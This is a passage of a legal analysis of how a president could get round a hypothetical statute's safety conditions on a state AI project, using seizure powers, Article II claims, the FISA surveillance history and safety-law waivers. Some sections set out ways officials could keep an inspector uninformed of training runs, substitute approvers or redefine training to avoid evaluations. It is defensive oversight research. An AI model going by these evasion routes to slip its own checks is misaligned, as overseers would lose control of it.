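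### Section 108 of the Atomic Energy Act

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 contains a wartime power over safety licences that only Congress can activate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian reactors and attaches safety conditions to each licence. Section 108 of the Act (42 U.S.C. 2138) applies "whenever the Congress declares that a state of war or national emergency exists". The commission can then use the power only if it judges that action is necessary to the common defence and security.

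If Congress declares war or a national emergency, the U.S. Code's *Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency* lets the government suspend any nuclear licence, recover nuclear material, or order a licensed plant to operate. The government must pay just compensation for any damage.

Section 108 requires a declaration by Congress, not one by the president under the NEA. Congress has not declared war since the act became law and appears not to have declared a national emergency either, so the commission has probably never been able to use the section.

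Suspending a licence under Section 108 takes away an operator's permission to run a reactor but does not relax the safety rules. The power to order a plant to operate is more dangerous, because the section does not specify whether the licence's safety conditions still apply to a plant running under such an order. The commission could argue that they do not.

The commission has also created an easier route by regulation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Specific terms and conditions of licenses*, a reactor operator may depart from a licence condition in a "national security emergency", which the president can establish by order. The departure must be reasonable and immediately needed for national security objectives that the national command authority (the president and the defence secretary) has designated through the commission. It is allowed only if the operator sees no immediate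 way to meet those objectives while obeying the licence.

This rule permits individual departures, not the suspension of whole licences, so it does not directly contradict section 108. But it gives the president a role in relaxing reactor safety that section 108 reserves for Congress. The same could happen to condition 1 if Congress let an agency write the detailed rules for evaluations. Even if the example statute allowed exceptions only after a vote of Congress, the agency might write its own smaller exception that a presidential order could activate.

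### Seizing a plant

Two statutes let the president order goods from a company and seize its plant if it refuses. Only one requires war or the threat of war.

The first is 10 U.S.C. 4882, *Industrial mobilization*, which was section 2538 until January 2022. It applies "in time of war or when war is imminent" and lets the president order products or materials of a type that a company makes or could make. If the company refuses to make them, give them priority or sell them at a reasonable price, the government may take immediate possession of any plant that can produce arms or "necessary supplies for the armed forces". The government must pay fair rent. Anyone who disobeys can go to prison for up to three years. In 1918 the War Department used a forerunner of this law to take over the gunmaker Smith & Wesson, which had rejected a ruling in a labour dispute.

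The second statute, 50 U.S.C. 3816 (formerly section 468 in an appendix to the code), is the part of the Selective Service Act that the government can use for priority orders when the DPA lapses. The president need only determine that prompt delivery is in the interest of national security, but Congress must already have authorised the purchase exclusively for the armed forces or for the atomic weapons programme.

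The U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* also requires the government to notify the armed services committees of any order above $25 million and wait for 60 days of continuous session. It lets either house block the order during that time, though the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house cannot veto executive action. The waiting period is probably still valid. It would be an obstacle to an expensive AI order, so a president in a hurry would prefer section 4882.

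The two statutes would apply easily to a chip factory but less easily to an AI developer, because they refer to "products", "articles" and "materials", whereas the DPA expressly covers services. The government could argue that a data centre is a plant and that a trained model is a necessary supply. A court might accept this for a model the company already sells to the armed forces, but would have more reason to doubt it for a training run whose output no one has bought yet.

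If the government seized the data centre, Condition 4 of the example statute might cease to apply, because it binds private suppliers and officials would be running the centre themselves. Conditions 1 to 3 would then bind those officials, because a federal body would be training or deploying the system. Seizure could therefore remove the supplier's monitoring but leave the government with the duty to pass evaluations and obey the inspector.

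Neither statute contains a phrase that sets other laws aside. Section 3816 expressly preserves state and federal laws on the health, safety and employment standards of employees in a seized plant. Congress probably included this clause to settle a doubt about workers' rights in plants under government control. Government lawyers might argue that the clause would have been unnecessary if all other laws continued to apply, but it would be a very indirect way to repeal every law that protects the public.

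### The claim that a president may disregard a statute

If no statute helps, the president's lawyers can turn to Article II of the Constitution, which makes the president commander in chief. They can argue that some military decisions belong to the president alone, so a statute is void to the extent that it controls those decisions. They can add that war requires speed, secrecy and a single commander, which a legislature cannot supply. Chief Justice Salmon Chase accepted part of this argument in a separate opinion in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), where he wrote that Congress may not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns".

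The Office of Legal Counsel extended the claim much further after the September 11 attacks. John Yoo, then a deputy in the office, advised on 25 September 2001 that no statute could limit the president's decisions about a terrorist threat or about the amount, method and timing of force used in response. In August 2002 the office advised that Congress could no more regulate the interrogation of enemy fighters than it could dictate battlefield tactics. The office withdrew the interrogation opinion in 2004, and in January 2009 it disowned several of the broadest claims from this period.

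The main argument against the claim is that the Constitution also gives Congress military powers, including the powers to raise and support armies, make rules for the armed forces and declare war. The Supreme Court enforced a limit set by Congress as early as *Little v. Barreme* (1804). During the undeclared naval war with France, Congress had authorised the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. The executive's instructions also covered ships sailing from French ports. A captain who followed them and seized a ship leaving a French port had to pay damages to its owners.

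In two articles titled *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb* (2008), David Barron and Martin Lederman found little support in the founding period for a general presidential power to disregard statutes on the conduct of war. They also found that presidents seldom claimed such a power before the mid-twentieth century, even in wars where Congress had legislated in detail. They do accept that Congress may not give ultimate command of the armed forces to anyone other than the president.

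*Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) supports their view. President George W. Bush had set up military commissions to try prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, and the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the commissions broke the rules Congress had made for military trials. The Court also said that the president may not disregard limits that Congress sets "in proper exercise of its own war powers". A future president could still argue that a particular limit was not a "proper" exercise of those powers, and the government had not claimed in *Hamdan* that the president could disregard such limits. But the Court ruled against the president during a conflict that Congress had authorised, and on the treatment of enemy prisoners, where a claim to military necessity is usually strong.

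Presidents can point to *Zivotofsky v. Kerry*, the 2015 case about passports and Jerusalem. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in dissent that the Court had never before accepted a president's direct defiance of an act of Congress in foreign affairs. The case gives little support for overriding AI safety conditions, because the majority declined to endorse a power over foreign affairs broader than the recognition of foreign states.

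### The surveillance law of 1978

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) was a harder obstacle than the example statute would be. Congress passed it in 1978, after a Senate inquiry found that presidents of both parties had used national security to justify wiretapping activists, journalists and political opponents. The Senate's report on the bill, quoted in the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (Offices of Inspectors General, 2009), described it as covering "all electronic surveillance" conducted within the United States for foreign intelligence. Officials generally needed an order for such surveillance from a special court that meets in secret.

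Congress tried to keep presidents from bypassing FISA. An exclusivity clause made FISA and the criminal wiretap laws the "exclusive means" of conducting electronic surveillance. Congress also repealed an older provision that had disclaimed any intention to limit the president's constitutional powers. An official who intentionally broke the law could go to prison for up to five years. After a declaration of war, the law allowed surveillance without a court order for 15 days. The House had wanted a year, but the two chambers settled on 15 days to give Congress time to amend the law if the war required it.

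President Bush authorised a programme outside these rules on 4 October 2001, about three weeks after Congress authorised force against those behind the attacks. The National Security Agency (NSA) began to intercept some international calls and emails without court orders, and to collect records of Americans' phone and internet communications in bulk. The president renewed the programme roughly every 45 days.

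Few people could object to the programme because few knew about it. According to the Offices of Inspectors General, the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, was the only person at the agency who helped develop the first authorisation. At the Office of Legal Counsel, Yoo worked on the programme without his superior's knowledge. His main opinion is dated 2 November, after the programme had begun.

Attorney General John Ashcroft certified the authorisations until March 2004. No law required him to, but officials told the inspectors general that his signature gave the programme "a sense of legitimacy" (quoted in emptywheel's *Working Thread on Warrantless Wiretapping IG Report*, 2009).

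In May 2002 Yoo wrote to the presiding judge of the surveillance court to defend the programme, and acknowledged that it conflicted with FISA, according to the Benton Institute's *Classified 2002 Letter on NSA Eavesdropping Is Made Public*. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General (2016) reports his argument that FISA unconstitutionally infringed the president's Article II powers insofar as it made the surveillance a crime. His opinions did not discuss *Youngstown*, the leading case on that question.

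### Internal objections and exposure

Jack Goldsmith took charge of the Office of Legal Counsel in October 2003 and concluded that Yoo's analysis was seriously flawed. By March 2004 he and the deputy attorney general, James Comey, believed they could not certify part of the programme as lawful. Comey was acting as attorney general because Ashcroft was in intensive care. On 10 March, the day before the authorisation expired, the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and the president's chief of staff went to the hospital to ask Ashcroft to sign the renewal, but he refused.

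Bush renewed the programme the next day with Gonzales's signature in place of the attorney general's. Comey and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign, as did other senior officials. Bush then agreed to changes, including a halt to the bulk collection of internet records. The collection resumed in July under an order from the surveillance court. Goldsmith wrote a new opinion in May that rested mainly on the 2001 authorisation to use force.

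FISA did not prevent the programme, but it probably helped to change it. Its exclusivity clause and criminal penalties gave government lawyers a strong reason to refuse to approve the programme, and the threat of mass resignations gave the president a reason to listen to them. Even so, the change came two and a half years after the programme began, and only because new officials arrived who were willing to question it.

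The public learned of the programme on 16 December 2005, when James Risen and Eric Lichtblau described it in the New York Times. The newspaper had held the story for about a year at the government's request. On 17 December Bush confirmed the interception of international communications but not the bulk collection of records. Gonzales (2006), by then attorney general, testified to the Senate in February and would discuss only what the president had confirmed. Most members of Congress therefore debated the law without knowing what the dispute of March 2004 had been about.

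### The white paper of January 2006

The Justice Department's *Legal Authorities Supporting the Activities of the National Security Agency* (2006), which lawyers call the white paper, defended the programme in four steps:

1. The authorisation of 2001 let the president use "all necessary and appropriate force". In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004) the Supreme Court had read this to include detaining enemy fighters, because detention is a fundamental part of waging war. Intercepting enemy communications is too, so Congress had authorised it.
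2. FISA made surveillance a crime "except as authorized by statute". The 2001 authorisation was a statute, so the programme did not violate FISA and the president was acting with the approval of Congress.
3. If the two laws were ambiguous, courts should read them together in a way that avoided a constitutional conflict.
4. If FISA did forbid the programme, it was unconstitutional as applied to this conflict.

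Under the first two steps, Congress had permitted the same surveillance, so the argument avoids Yoo's open conflict with Congress. The steps also make a phrase in the penalty section an exception to the whole act.

The 15-day rule is the best answer to this argument. Congress had decided that even a declared war, which gives a president more power at home than an authorisation does, should suspend FISA for only 15 days. It is hard to believe that a vaguer resolution that didn't mention surveillance suspended it indefinitely. The administration replied that the 15 days were meant to let Congress pass wartime legislation, and that the authorisation was such legislation. But Gonzales had told reporters in December that the administration had not asked Congress to amend FISA because members had advised that an amendment would be difficult or impossible to get. That fits poorly with the claim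 that Congress had already given its permission. The Supreme Court weakened the theory further in June 2006, when it held in *Hamdan* that the same authorisation did not override the rules on military trials.

No appeals court ruled on whether the programme was lawful. A federal judge in Detroit found it illegal in August 2006, but the Sixth Circuit dismissed the case the following year because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had listened to them. The administration placed the interceptions under surveillance court orders in January 2007, and nobody was prosecuted for authorising or running the programme.

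### What Congress changed in 2008

The FISA Amendments Act of July 2008 closed the gap that the white paper had relied on. Under the new exclusivity clause, another statute can authorise electronic surveillance only if it does so expressly, so a general authorisation to use force is no longer enough. Congress also ordered the inspectors general of five agencies to review the programme.

In other respects Congress gave the executive much of what it wanted. It let the government target foreigners abroad without a court order for each, even when the interception took place inside the United States. In emergencies, officials could now wait seven days instead of three before applying to the court. Telephone companies that had helped with the programme received retroactive immunity, which ended dozens of lawsuits against them.

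The new clause also does not affect the fourth step of the white paper. No wording can stop a president from claiming that the statute is unconstitutional. Clear wording does force the president to make that claim openly, even if only in an opinion that few people may read.

Ashcroft, Yoo and two other senior figures refused to be interviewed for the review, according to Democracy Now!'s *Gov't Report* (2009). The full report stayed classified until 2015, when the New York Times obtained a partial release through a lawsuit. Secrecy about legal opinions continues. In a letter published by Senator Mark Kelly's office (2026), senators asked Trump to release the opinion behind his claim that hostilities with Iran had terminated.

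### The inspector and the named human

The constitutional claim would be fairly weak against condition 2. Training a model is more like developing a weapon than conducting a campaign, and Congress has long decided which weapons the government may develop. A federal law against biological weapons, for instance, applies in war and peace. The president's best argument would start from the limit Barron and Lederman accept. An inspector outside the chain of command who can order a military laboratory to stop might look like a rival commander. Congress could reply that the inspector only enforces a legal limit, much as a court does, and does not tell the forces how to fight.

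A president might find it easier to keep the inspector uninformed than to defy a halt. The NSA's inspector general did not learn of the surveillance programme until August 2002, ten months after it began, and a training run can finish in less time. The project could place a run in a separate classified programme and withhold clearance from the inspector, and the example statute does not expressly entitle the inspector to know about every run. A large run would be harder to hide completely because it needs so much computing power and electricity, but its suppliers need not know what the project is training or whether the last evaluation failed.

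Condition 3 comes closer to the president's core military powers, at least for weapons. If it required approval from an official the president could not overrule, a president at war could argue that Congress had given that official control over part of the fighting. The argument would lose most of its force if the president could choose the approver or give the approval personally, because the statute would then require only that a human make the decision. The argument is also much weaker for a domestic power grid, which, like the steel mills, is a civilian system even in wartime.

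The events of March 2004 suggest how a president might get around a refusal. When Ashcroft and Comey would not sign, Bush had Gonzales sign instead, which he could do because no statute required the attorney general's signature. Condition 3 does require approval from a named person, so a substitute's signature would clearly breach it. But if the weapon were classified, Congress and the courts would probably learn of the substitution only if someone inside the project told them.

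## Waivers written into safety laws

When a safety law includes a waiver, Congress has agreed in advance that an official may set the requirement aside. Using the waiver therefore falls into Jackson's category of strongest presidential power, as long as the official makes the required finding. The president does not need to stretch the DPA or claim power under the Constitution.

Of the five existing waivers with records worth comparing, the border-barrier power differs from the others because Congress put it in an immigration act and it can be used to waive safety laws on every subject.

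| Waiver | Who decides | Required finding | How long it lasts | Notice and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border barriers: section 102(c) of the 1996 immigration act | Homeland security secretary | The waiver is necessary to build barriers and roads quickly | No limit | Notice in the Federal Register; courts may hear only constitutional claims, filed within 60 days |
| Endangered species: section 7(j) of the Endangered Species Act | Defence secretary, whose finding obliges a committee to grant the exemption | The exemption is necessary for national security | Permanent, unless certain conditions arise | Challenge in a court of appeals within 90 days |
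| Toxic air pollution: section 112(i)(4) of the Clean Air Act | President | The technology to comply is not available, and an exemption is in the interests of national security | Two years, renewable | Report to Congress; the government denies that courts may review the findings |
| Power plants: section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act | Energy secretary | A war, or an emergency such as a shortage of electricity | 90 days if the order may conflict with environmental law, renewable | Request to the department for rehearing, then a court of appeals |
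| Troops' consent to unapproved drugs: 10 U.S.C. 1107 | President, in writing | Obtaining consent is not in the interests of national security | One particular military operation, and at most a year under a 1999 executive order | Notice to the defence committees of Congress; no special rule on court review |

### Border barriers

The 1996 version of section 102(c) let the government set aside only two environmental laws. In 2005, Congress extended it to "all legal requirements". The secretary has to find only that the waiver will help get barriers built quickly, not that there is an emergency or a threat. In a November 2025 notice for part of Arizona, the Department of Homeland Security (2025) described this decision as being in the secretary's "sole discretion".

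Administrations of both parties have used the power. The George W. Bush administration published five waivers between 2005 and 2008, and the Biden administration waived 26 laws for a stretch of south Texas in October 2023. Waivers have become routine under President Trump. In August 2025 the Department of Homeland Security waived 31 laws in the Rio Grande Valley, allowing construction across 13 wildlife refuges, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS waives statutory requirements to expedite border wall projects* (2025). The American Immigration Lawyers Association's *DHS Issues Nine Waivers for Border Wall* (2025) lists nine more that took effect on a single day that October. With later notices in November, December and May, the department issued at least 13 waivers in under nine months.

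Nobody outside the Department of Homeland Security has to check its waivers before they take effect. A waiver notice from May 2026 described the wrong part of Texas, and the department's *Determination Pursuant to Section 102* (2026) corrected the mistake on 9 June, more than three weeks later.

Courts have mostly rejected challenges to the waivers. In 2007 and 2008, federal trial judges rejected the argument that Congress had handed its lawmaking power to a cabinet secretary, and the Supreme Court declined to hear either case. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit also upheld the use of waivers for barrier projects in California.

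Congress would be unlikely to put such a sweeping clause in an AI safety law, but it might well put one in the law that sets up the state AI project, to speed up data centre construction. A clause limited to construction would leave the four conditions in force, much as the military construction power would. But if the clause also covered the "development" of frontier systems, an official could waive all four conditions, and nothing in the text of the example statute would show this.

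### Oil and gas in the Gulf of Mexico

The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to make sure that what they do, fund or permit is unlikely to jeopardise a protected species. To check this, they consult two federal wildlife services. An agency that cannot comply may apply for an exemption to the Endangered Species Committee, nicknamed the God Squad, which has six federal officials and one member from each affected state.

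Under the ordinary procedure, the Endangered Species Committee must find, among other things, that the project has no reasonable alternative and that its benefits outweigh those of other courses of action. It has granted two exemptions this way, in 1979 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026).

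Section 7(j) of the Endangered Species Act provides a shortcut to an exemption. If the defence secretary finds that an exemption is necessary for national security, the Endangered Species Committee "shall" grant it. Endangered Species Law and Policy's *God Squad Grants Endangered Species Exemption* points out that the act sets no process for making that finding. Congress added the section in 1978, and nobody used it for more than 47 years.

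On 31 March 2026, the committee voted unanimously to exempt oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had made the finding. Hegseth was concerned that lawsuits by environmental groups might stop production, which would disrupt military operations and benefit Iran and Russia. He did not claim that the act had stopped production. A court had struck down the wildlife services' main analysis of Gulf drilling in 2024, but the Congressional Research Service notes that a replacement was ready in time and that companies had been complying with its protective measures.

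The exemption covers all current leases in the area and new ones issued through 2029. The analysis behind it covers activities over a lease's projected 40-year life. One affected species is Rice's whale, and the government estimated in 2022 that 51 were left. Some protections remain because the committee defined the exempted activities to include certain measures to avoid or reduce harm. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agencies had required these measures before they consulted the wildlife services. If that is right, the exemption may have dropped the protections that the services added for the whale.

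In June, a judge dismissed a challenge to the replacement analysis because the exemption had made the case moot, according to *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis* (Farah, 2026).

By the end of November, no court had ruled on whether the exemption itself was legal. Trial courts dismissed three challenges to it that month. In the last, on 23 November, the judge held that only an appeals court could hear the case, even though the plaintiffs said the committee had skipped required procedures. Other cases are pending in the Fifth Circuit, according to DefendAnimals.net's *Judge Dismisses Gulf Wildlife Exemption Suit, Citing Appeals-Court Jurisdiction* (2026).

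Copying section 7(j) into the example statute would be dangerous for two reasons. The defence secretary might be in charge of the state AI project, and would then decide whether to exempt it from its safety conditions. And if the prospect of a lawsuit can justify an exemption, the inspector's order to halt the project could justify one too, since a halt is meant to cause delay.

### Toxic air pollution

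The Clean Air Act waiver looks much stricter. The president has to decide personally and make two findings, including a factual finding that the technology to comply is not available. A version of the power dates from 1970, but no president used it before 2025.

In March 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to request exemptions by email. Olalde's *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* (2026) draws on 3,000 pages of emails and reports that the White House approved more than 180 requests, for plants in 38 states and Puerto Rico. NRDC's *A Free Pass to Polluters* counts seven times in 2025 that President Trump invoked the section that allows these exemptions.

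The exemptions cover about a third of the country's coal-fired power plants, nearly 45% of its commercial sterilisers and one of its two working copper smelters. They also cover every plant that makes coke for steel or processes taconite, a type of iron ore. In July 2026 Trump added another 20 petrochemical plants. These figures come from Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions* (2026), an article by a lawyer for NRDC, an environmental group suing over the exemptions.

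The article makes a good case that the factual finding was often untrue. Some power plants and sterilisers had already reported emissions low enough to meet the new standards. The EPA concluded in October 2025 that the standards for coke plants would cause no significant immediate difficulty, but six weeks later the president determined that the technology to meet them was not available. Some of the rules required practices, such as regular checks for leaks, rather than technology.

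The U.S. government's main defense is that courts may not examine the findings. *Government Response Plaintiff Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), its brief in the petrochemical case, argues that the Clean Air Act's system of judicial review rules out the suit and that a court may not order relief against the president. It adds that the claim would fail anyway under the strict test for showing that an official has exceeded statutory powers. NRDC and its partners had five suits pending in August 2026. If the government wins, a president will be able to use the waiver by reciting the two findings, whether or not they are true.

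Requiring the same two findings would be an even weaker safeguard in an AI law. Suppose the president could waive condition 1 on finding that the technology to carry out an evaluation was not available. An outsider can test such a claim about pollution controls because they are mature, but methods for evaluating frontier systems are not mature enough for that. A president could often say truthfully that no reliable test existed for some danger, and the waiver would be easiest to justify for the dangers that evaluators understand least.

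### Power plants kept open

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order a power plant to run during a war or when an emergency threatens the electricity supply. If the order may conflict with environmental law, the secretary must limit it to the hours necessary and keep it consistent with that law as far as practicable. The section waives liability for a company that breaks environmental law by obeying the order.

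Congress added these terms in 2015, after generating companies had faced penalties for exceeding pollution limits under emergency orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* describes them as essentially a waiver of federal, state and local environmental law. To renew an order after 90 days, the secretary must consult the responsible environmental agency. The renewed order must include the conditions the agency considers necessary, unless the secretary explains why they would defeat the order's purpose.

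Until 2025, the Energy Department used section 202(c) for short crises such as blackouts after storms. On 23 May 2025, it ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, eight days before its planned retirement. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) reports that regulators had already found that the grid did not need the plant. By May 2026 the department had issued its fifth order for the plant, which the Michigan Attorney General's *Request Intervention, Rehearing and Stay* (2026) calls "Campbell V". Inside Climate News reported that the energy secretary had by then blocked the retirement of six coal and oil plants.

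In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), decided on 11 September, three D.C. Circuit judges unanimously held that the section requires a risk of substantial harm that calls for immediate action by the department in particular. They rejected the government's argument that it alone could decide whether an energy emergency existed, and warned that the government's reading would invite "frequent federal interventions" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

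This ruling is the clearest defeat for the government under any of the five waivers, but it came almost 16 months after the first order. *Michigan Coal Ruling Limits Federal Emergency Power* (Greene, 2026) explains that the court set aside only that order, which had expired in August 2025. Electricity customers across the Midwest may still have to pay for keeping the plant open. *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (Danis, 2026) puts the cost at up to $180 million by March 2026.

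The plant's owner, Consumers Energy, joined the case to protect its right to recover its costs, not to challenge the order. An AI supplier with similar protection might also not challenge a government order to remove a safeguard.

The ruling would be of limited help in defending a safety condition. The judges relied partly on the states' long-standing authority over power plants, which has no equivalent in a federal AI project. They also interpreted only the word "emergency", but Section 202(c) also applies during "any war in which the United States is engaged", and the department could try to rely on the war with Iran in future orders. If the example statute had a waiver for war as well as for emergencies, a president who lost on one ground could turn to the other.

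### Troops' consent to unapproved drugs

During the Gulf War of 1991, the Food and Drug Administration let the Pentagon give troops pills to protect against nerve gas and a vaccine against botulinum toxin without their consent. A federal appeals court upheld the rule that allowed this. The Pentagon kept poor records of who had received what, and many veterans later reported unexplained illnesses. In 1998 Congress decided that only the president could waive consent.

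No president is known to have granted a waiver under that law, although the Pentagon had a clear reason to request one in December 2003. Some troops had sued over compulsory anthrax vaccination, and a federal judge halted it because the FDA had not properly approved the vaccine for inhaled anthrax. To keep vaccinating troops, the Pentagon needed either their consent or a waiver from the president.

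President Bush did not sign a waiver. The Pentagon had always argued that the anthrax vaccine was approved for this use and that the consent rule therefore did not apply. In 2005 the FDA allowed voluntary vaccination under a separate emergency power and then confirmed the approval. The Pentagon later made vaccination compulsory again for many troops.

When a waiver is hard to use, officials have more reason to argue that they do not need one. Condition 1, for example, applies when the project trains a system "further". Officials without an easy waiver might say that the project was only adjusting the system, or that it was training a new one and the failed evaluation did not count.

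### Waivers in the government's own AI rules

Existing federal AI rules also contain waivers, but most of these rules are executive policy. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security systems. It banned some uses and required minimum practices, such as testing and risk assessment, for high-impact uses.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive a minimum practice for a particular system. The officer had to find in writing that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations" or exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer could not delegate the decision, and had to track waivers and report them to superiors.

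The ground about impeding operations is the easiest to meet. Officials running a state AI project in a race with a rival would regard almost any delay as an unacceptable impediment, and the person judging the claim would work for the same agency.

A president who wants different rules does not need a waiver. In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump set a new policy for the national security agencies. It calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and directs agencies to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

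In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued a memorandum on civilian uses of AI. It requires agencies to test high-impact AI before they use it, assess its effects and keep it under human oversight. Agencies can waive these requirements under a provision that closely resembles the 2024 waiver and uses the same phrase about impeding critical operations. They must report waivers to the Office and publish a summary of them, which would make abuse easier to spot. But the memorandum does not apply to national security systems, so it would not cover most of what a classified state AI project did.

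Pentagon Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Senior officials must review most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews "in cases of urgent military need", but cannot waive the separate legal review. This distinction is useful for condition 3 because it lets the Pentagon move faster without letting it field a weapon its own lawyers consider illegal.

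The directive does not limit the number of waivers or define urgency, and the defence secretary can rewrite it. Congress has responded mainly by requiring the Pentagon to share information. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees when it changes the directive, and a 2024 law requires yearly reports on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves, including any waivers.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would restrict the Pentagon's use of AI to kill without human authorisation, to carry out mass surveillance of Americans and to launch nuclear weapons. If Congress let the defence secretary waive the rule on lethal force, the waiver would carry the same risk as section 7(j), because the secretary is responsible for the operations that the rule would slow down. An earlier bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence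 Act of 2023, which did not pass, would have barred spending on nuclear launches without meaningful human control and had no waiver. A rule without a waiver is easier to justify for nuclear launches than for evaluations, because it is hard to think of an emergency in which the country would be safer if no human made the decision to launch.

### Which features went with narrow use

The border waiver became routine, which is unsurprising given its terms. One official decides alone, does not have to find that anything unusual has happened, and can set aside dozens of laws at once with no end date. By contrast, the troops' waiver releases the Pentagon from one requirement for one operation, and the president must take personal responsibility for giving soldiers an unapproved drug without their consent.

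The other three waivers fit this pattern less well. Making the president responsible for the Clean Air Act waiver did not keep it narrow, perhaps because Trump could exempt dozens of plants in one proclamation. The burden fell mostly on the plants' neighbours, who had no part in the decision. The department kept Campbell open for more than a year despite the 90-day limit on power-plant orders. The finding under the Endangered Species Act had to come from a cabinet secretary with national responsibilities, and he used it to exempt an entire regional industry.

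Demand for a waiver may matter more than any of these terms. Power companies, chemical manufacturers and the border agency all gain when the government waives a rule, and dozens of companies asked for the air-pollution exemptions. Few people outside the Pentagon gain when troops lose the right to refuse a drug. A waiver for a state AI project would be closer to the first group, since the project's managers, its suppliers and the president could all want to keep training its models.

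Five examples cannot establish which terms work. Three of the waivers were unused or seldom used for decades, until a single administration used them heavily or sweepingly in 2025 and 2026. New wording probably does not explain the change, since even the 2015 amendment to section 202(c) came ten years before the Campbell orders. The earlier restraint may have depended more on the presidents of the time than on the text. The same could be true of the troops' waiver, which no president has had strong reason to use since the anthrax dispute. These five waivers are also well known partly because people fought over them, and federal law contains many other national-security waivers that attract little attention.

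The record is better evidence that a safeguard can fail than that one works, because a single counterexample is enough to show that it can fail. Congress should therefore not expect a short time limit or a presidential signature to keep an AI waiver narrow. The Campbell ruling gives some support to a factual trigger that courts can review, but the government disputes that courts can review the trigger in the Clean Air Act.

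## What courts and Congress can stop, and how fast

A court can examine a president's finding only if someone brings a case. That person has to learn of the override, show that it harms them personally, and answer the government's objections about presidential discretion, secrecy and national security. Congress does not face those obstacles, but it needs two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency that the president wants to keep.

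### Learning of the override and showing an injury

The president must publish a declaration of emergency, but nobody has to publish a rated order, a contract amendment or a classified directive. The warrantless surveillance programme ran for four years before a newspaper exposed it.

A challenger also needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the override caused and that a court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a surveillance law because they believed the government was probably intercepting their calls. The Supreme Court dismissed the case 5–4 because the plaintiffs could not show that interception was "certainly impending". Someone who feared a disaster from an unevaluated AI system would have a similar problem, since the danger is uncertain and everyone shares it.

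A supplier ordered to remove the safeguards in condition 4 would have standing to sue, because the government would be directing what it does with its own product. Conditions 1 to 3 restrain the government, so if it breached them, a court might not recognise anyone as injured until the system caused harm.

### Whether a court may review the president's decision

The leading case on presidential discretion is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dalton v. Specter* (1994). Under a 1990 act, the defence secretary and an independent commission drew up a list of military bases to close, and the president could accept or reject only the whole list. Opponents of closing the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard said that officials had withheld information from the commission and that the commission had held closed meetings. The Court refused to consider these complaints because the general statute on agency decisions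 lets courts review only an agency's final action. The list was a recommendation, the president made the final decision, and the president is not an agency.

The Court also held that a president who exceeds a statutory power does not automatically violate the Constitution. It distinguished the steel seizure, where the government had claimed no statutory authority. A president's lawyers therefore have a second reason to cite a statute, even one that fits badly. If they say that the DPA allows training to continue after a failed evaluation, the challenger's main claim becomes a dispute about the DPA, and the challenger may be unable to sue on constitutional grounds.

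*Dalton* would not necessarily defeat a suit to enforce condition 1. The body that resumes training is an agency, and its decision has direct effects, unlike a recommendation. Condition 1 also leaves no choice, unlike the 1990 act, which left the choice to the president. In *Dalton*, the Court assumed, without deciding, that judges can hear some claims that a president broke a statutory command. Condition 1 is also a specific prohibition. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Court confined one form of review that does not depend on the general statute to cases where an agency exceeds its powers and violates such a prohibition.

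A waiver would considerably weaken the challenger's position. If the example statute let the president suspend evaluations after finding that national security required it, a court applying *Dalton* would probably refuse to review that finding.

Even when a court reviews a president's finding, it may require little support for it, as *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) shows. President Trump had restricted entry by nationals of several mostly Muslim countries, under a law that applies when the president "finds" that their entry would harm national interests. The challengers said that security was a pretext for hostility to Muslims. *The Limits of Deference* (McPherson 2026) explains that the majority accepted the security rationale because there was some evidence for it. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor called that rationale "window dressing." A president would find it easier to produce some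 evidence of a rival's progress in AI, most of which would come from intelligence agencies.

### Secret evidence

The government can ask a court to exclude evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court recognised this state secrets privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), when the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash sought the Air Force's accident report. The justices upheld the refusal without reading the report. The report, declassified decades later, described maintenance failures and contained no details of the secret equipment on board.

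If a judge excludes evidence under the state secrets privilege, the case can continue without it, but the judge may dismiss the case if it cannot be tried without risking disclosure of the secrets. Someone challenging a classified training run would need the evaluation results, the inspector's order and the training records, and the government could claim the privilege over all three. A public presidential order to keep training would reduce this problem, because the challenger could use it to prove much of the breach.

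The example statute contains no procedure for handling secret evidence, and adding one might not stop the government from invoking the state secrets privilege. FISA requires judges to review certain surveillance material in private, but in *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022) the Supreme Court unanimously held that this procedure had not displaced the privilege.

### Where judges now defer

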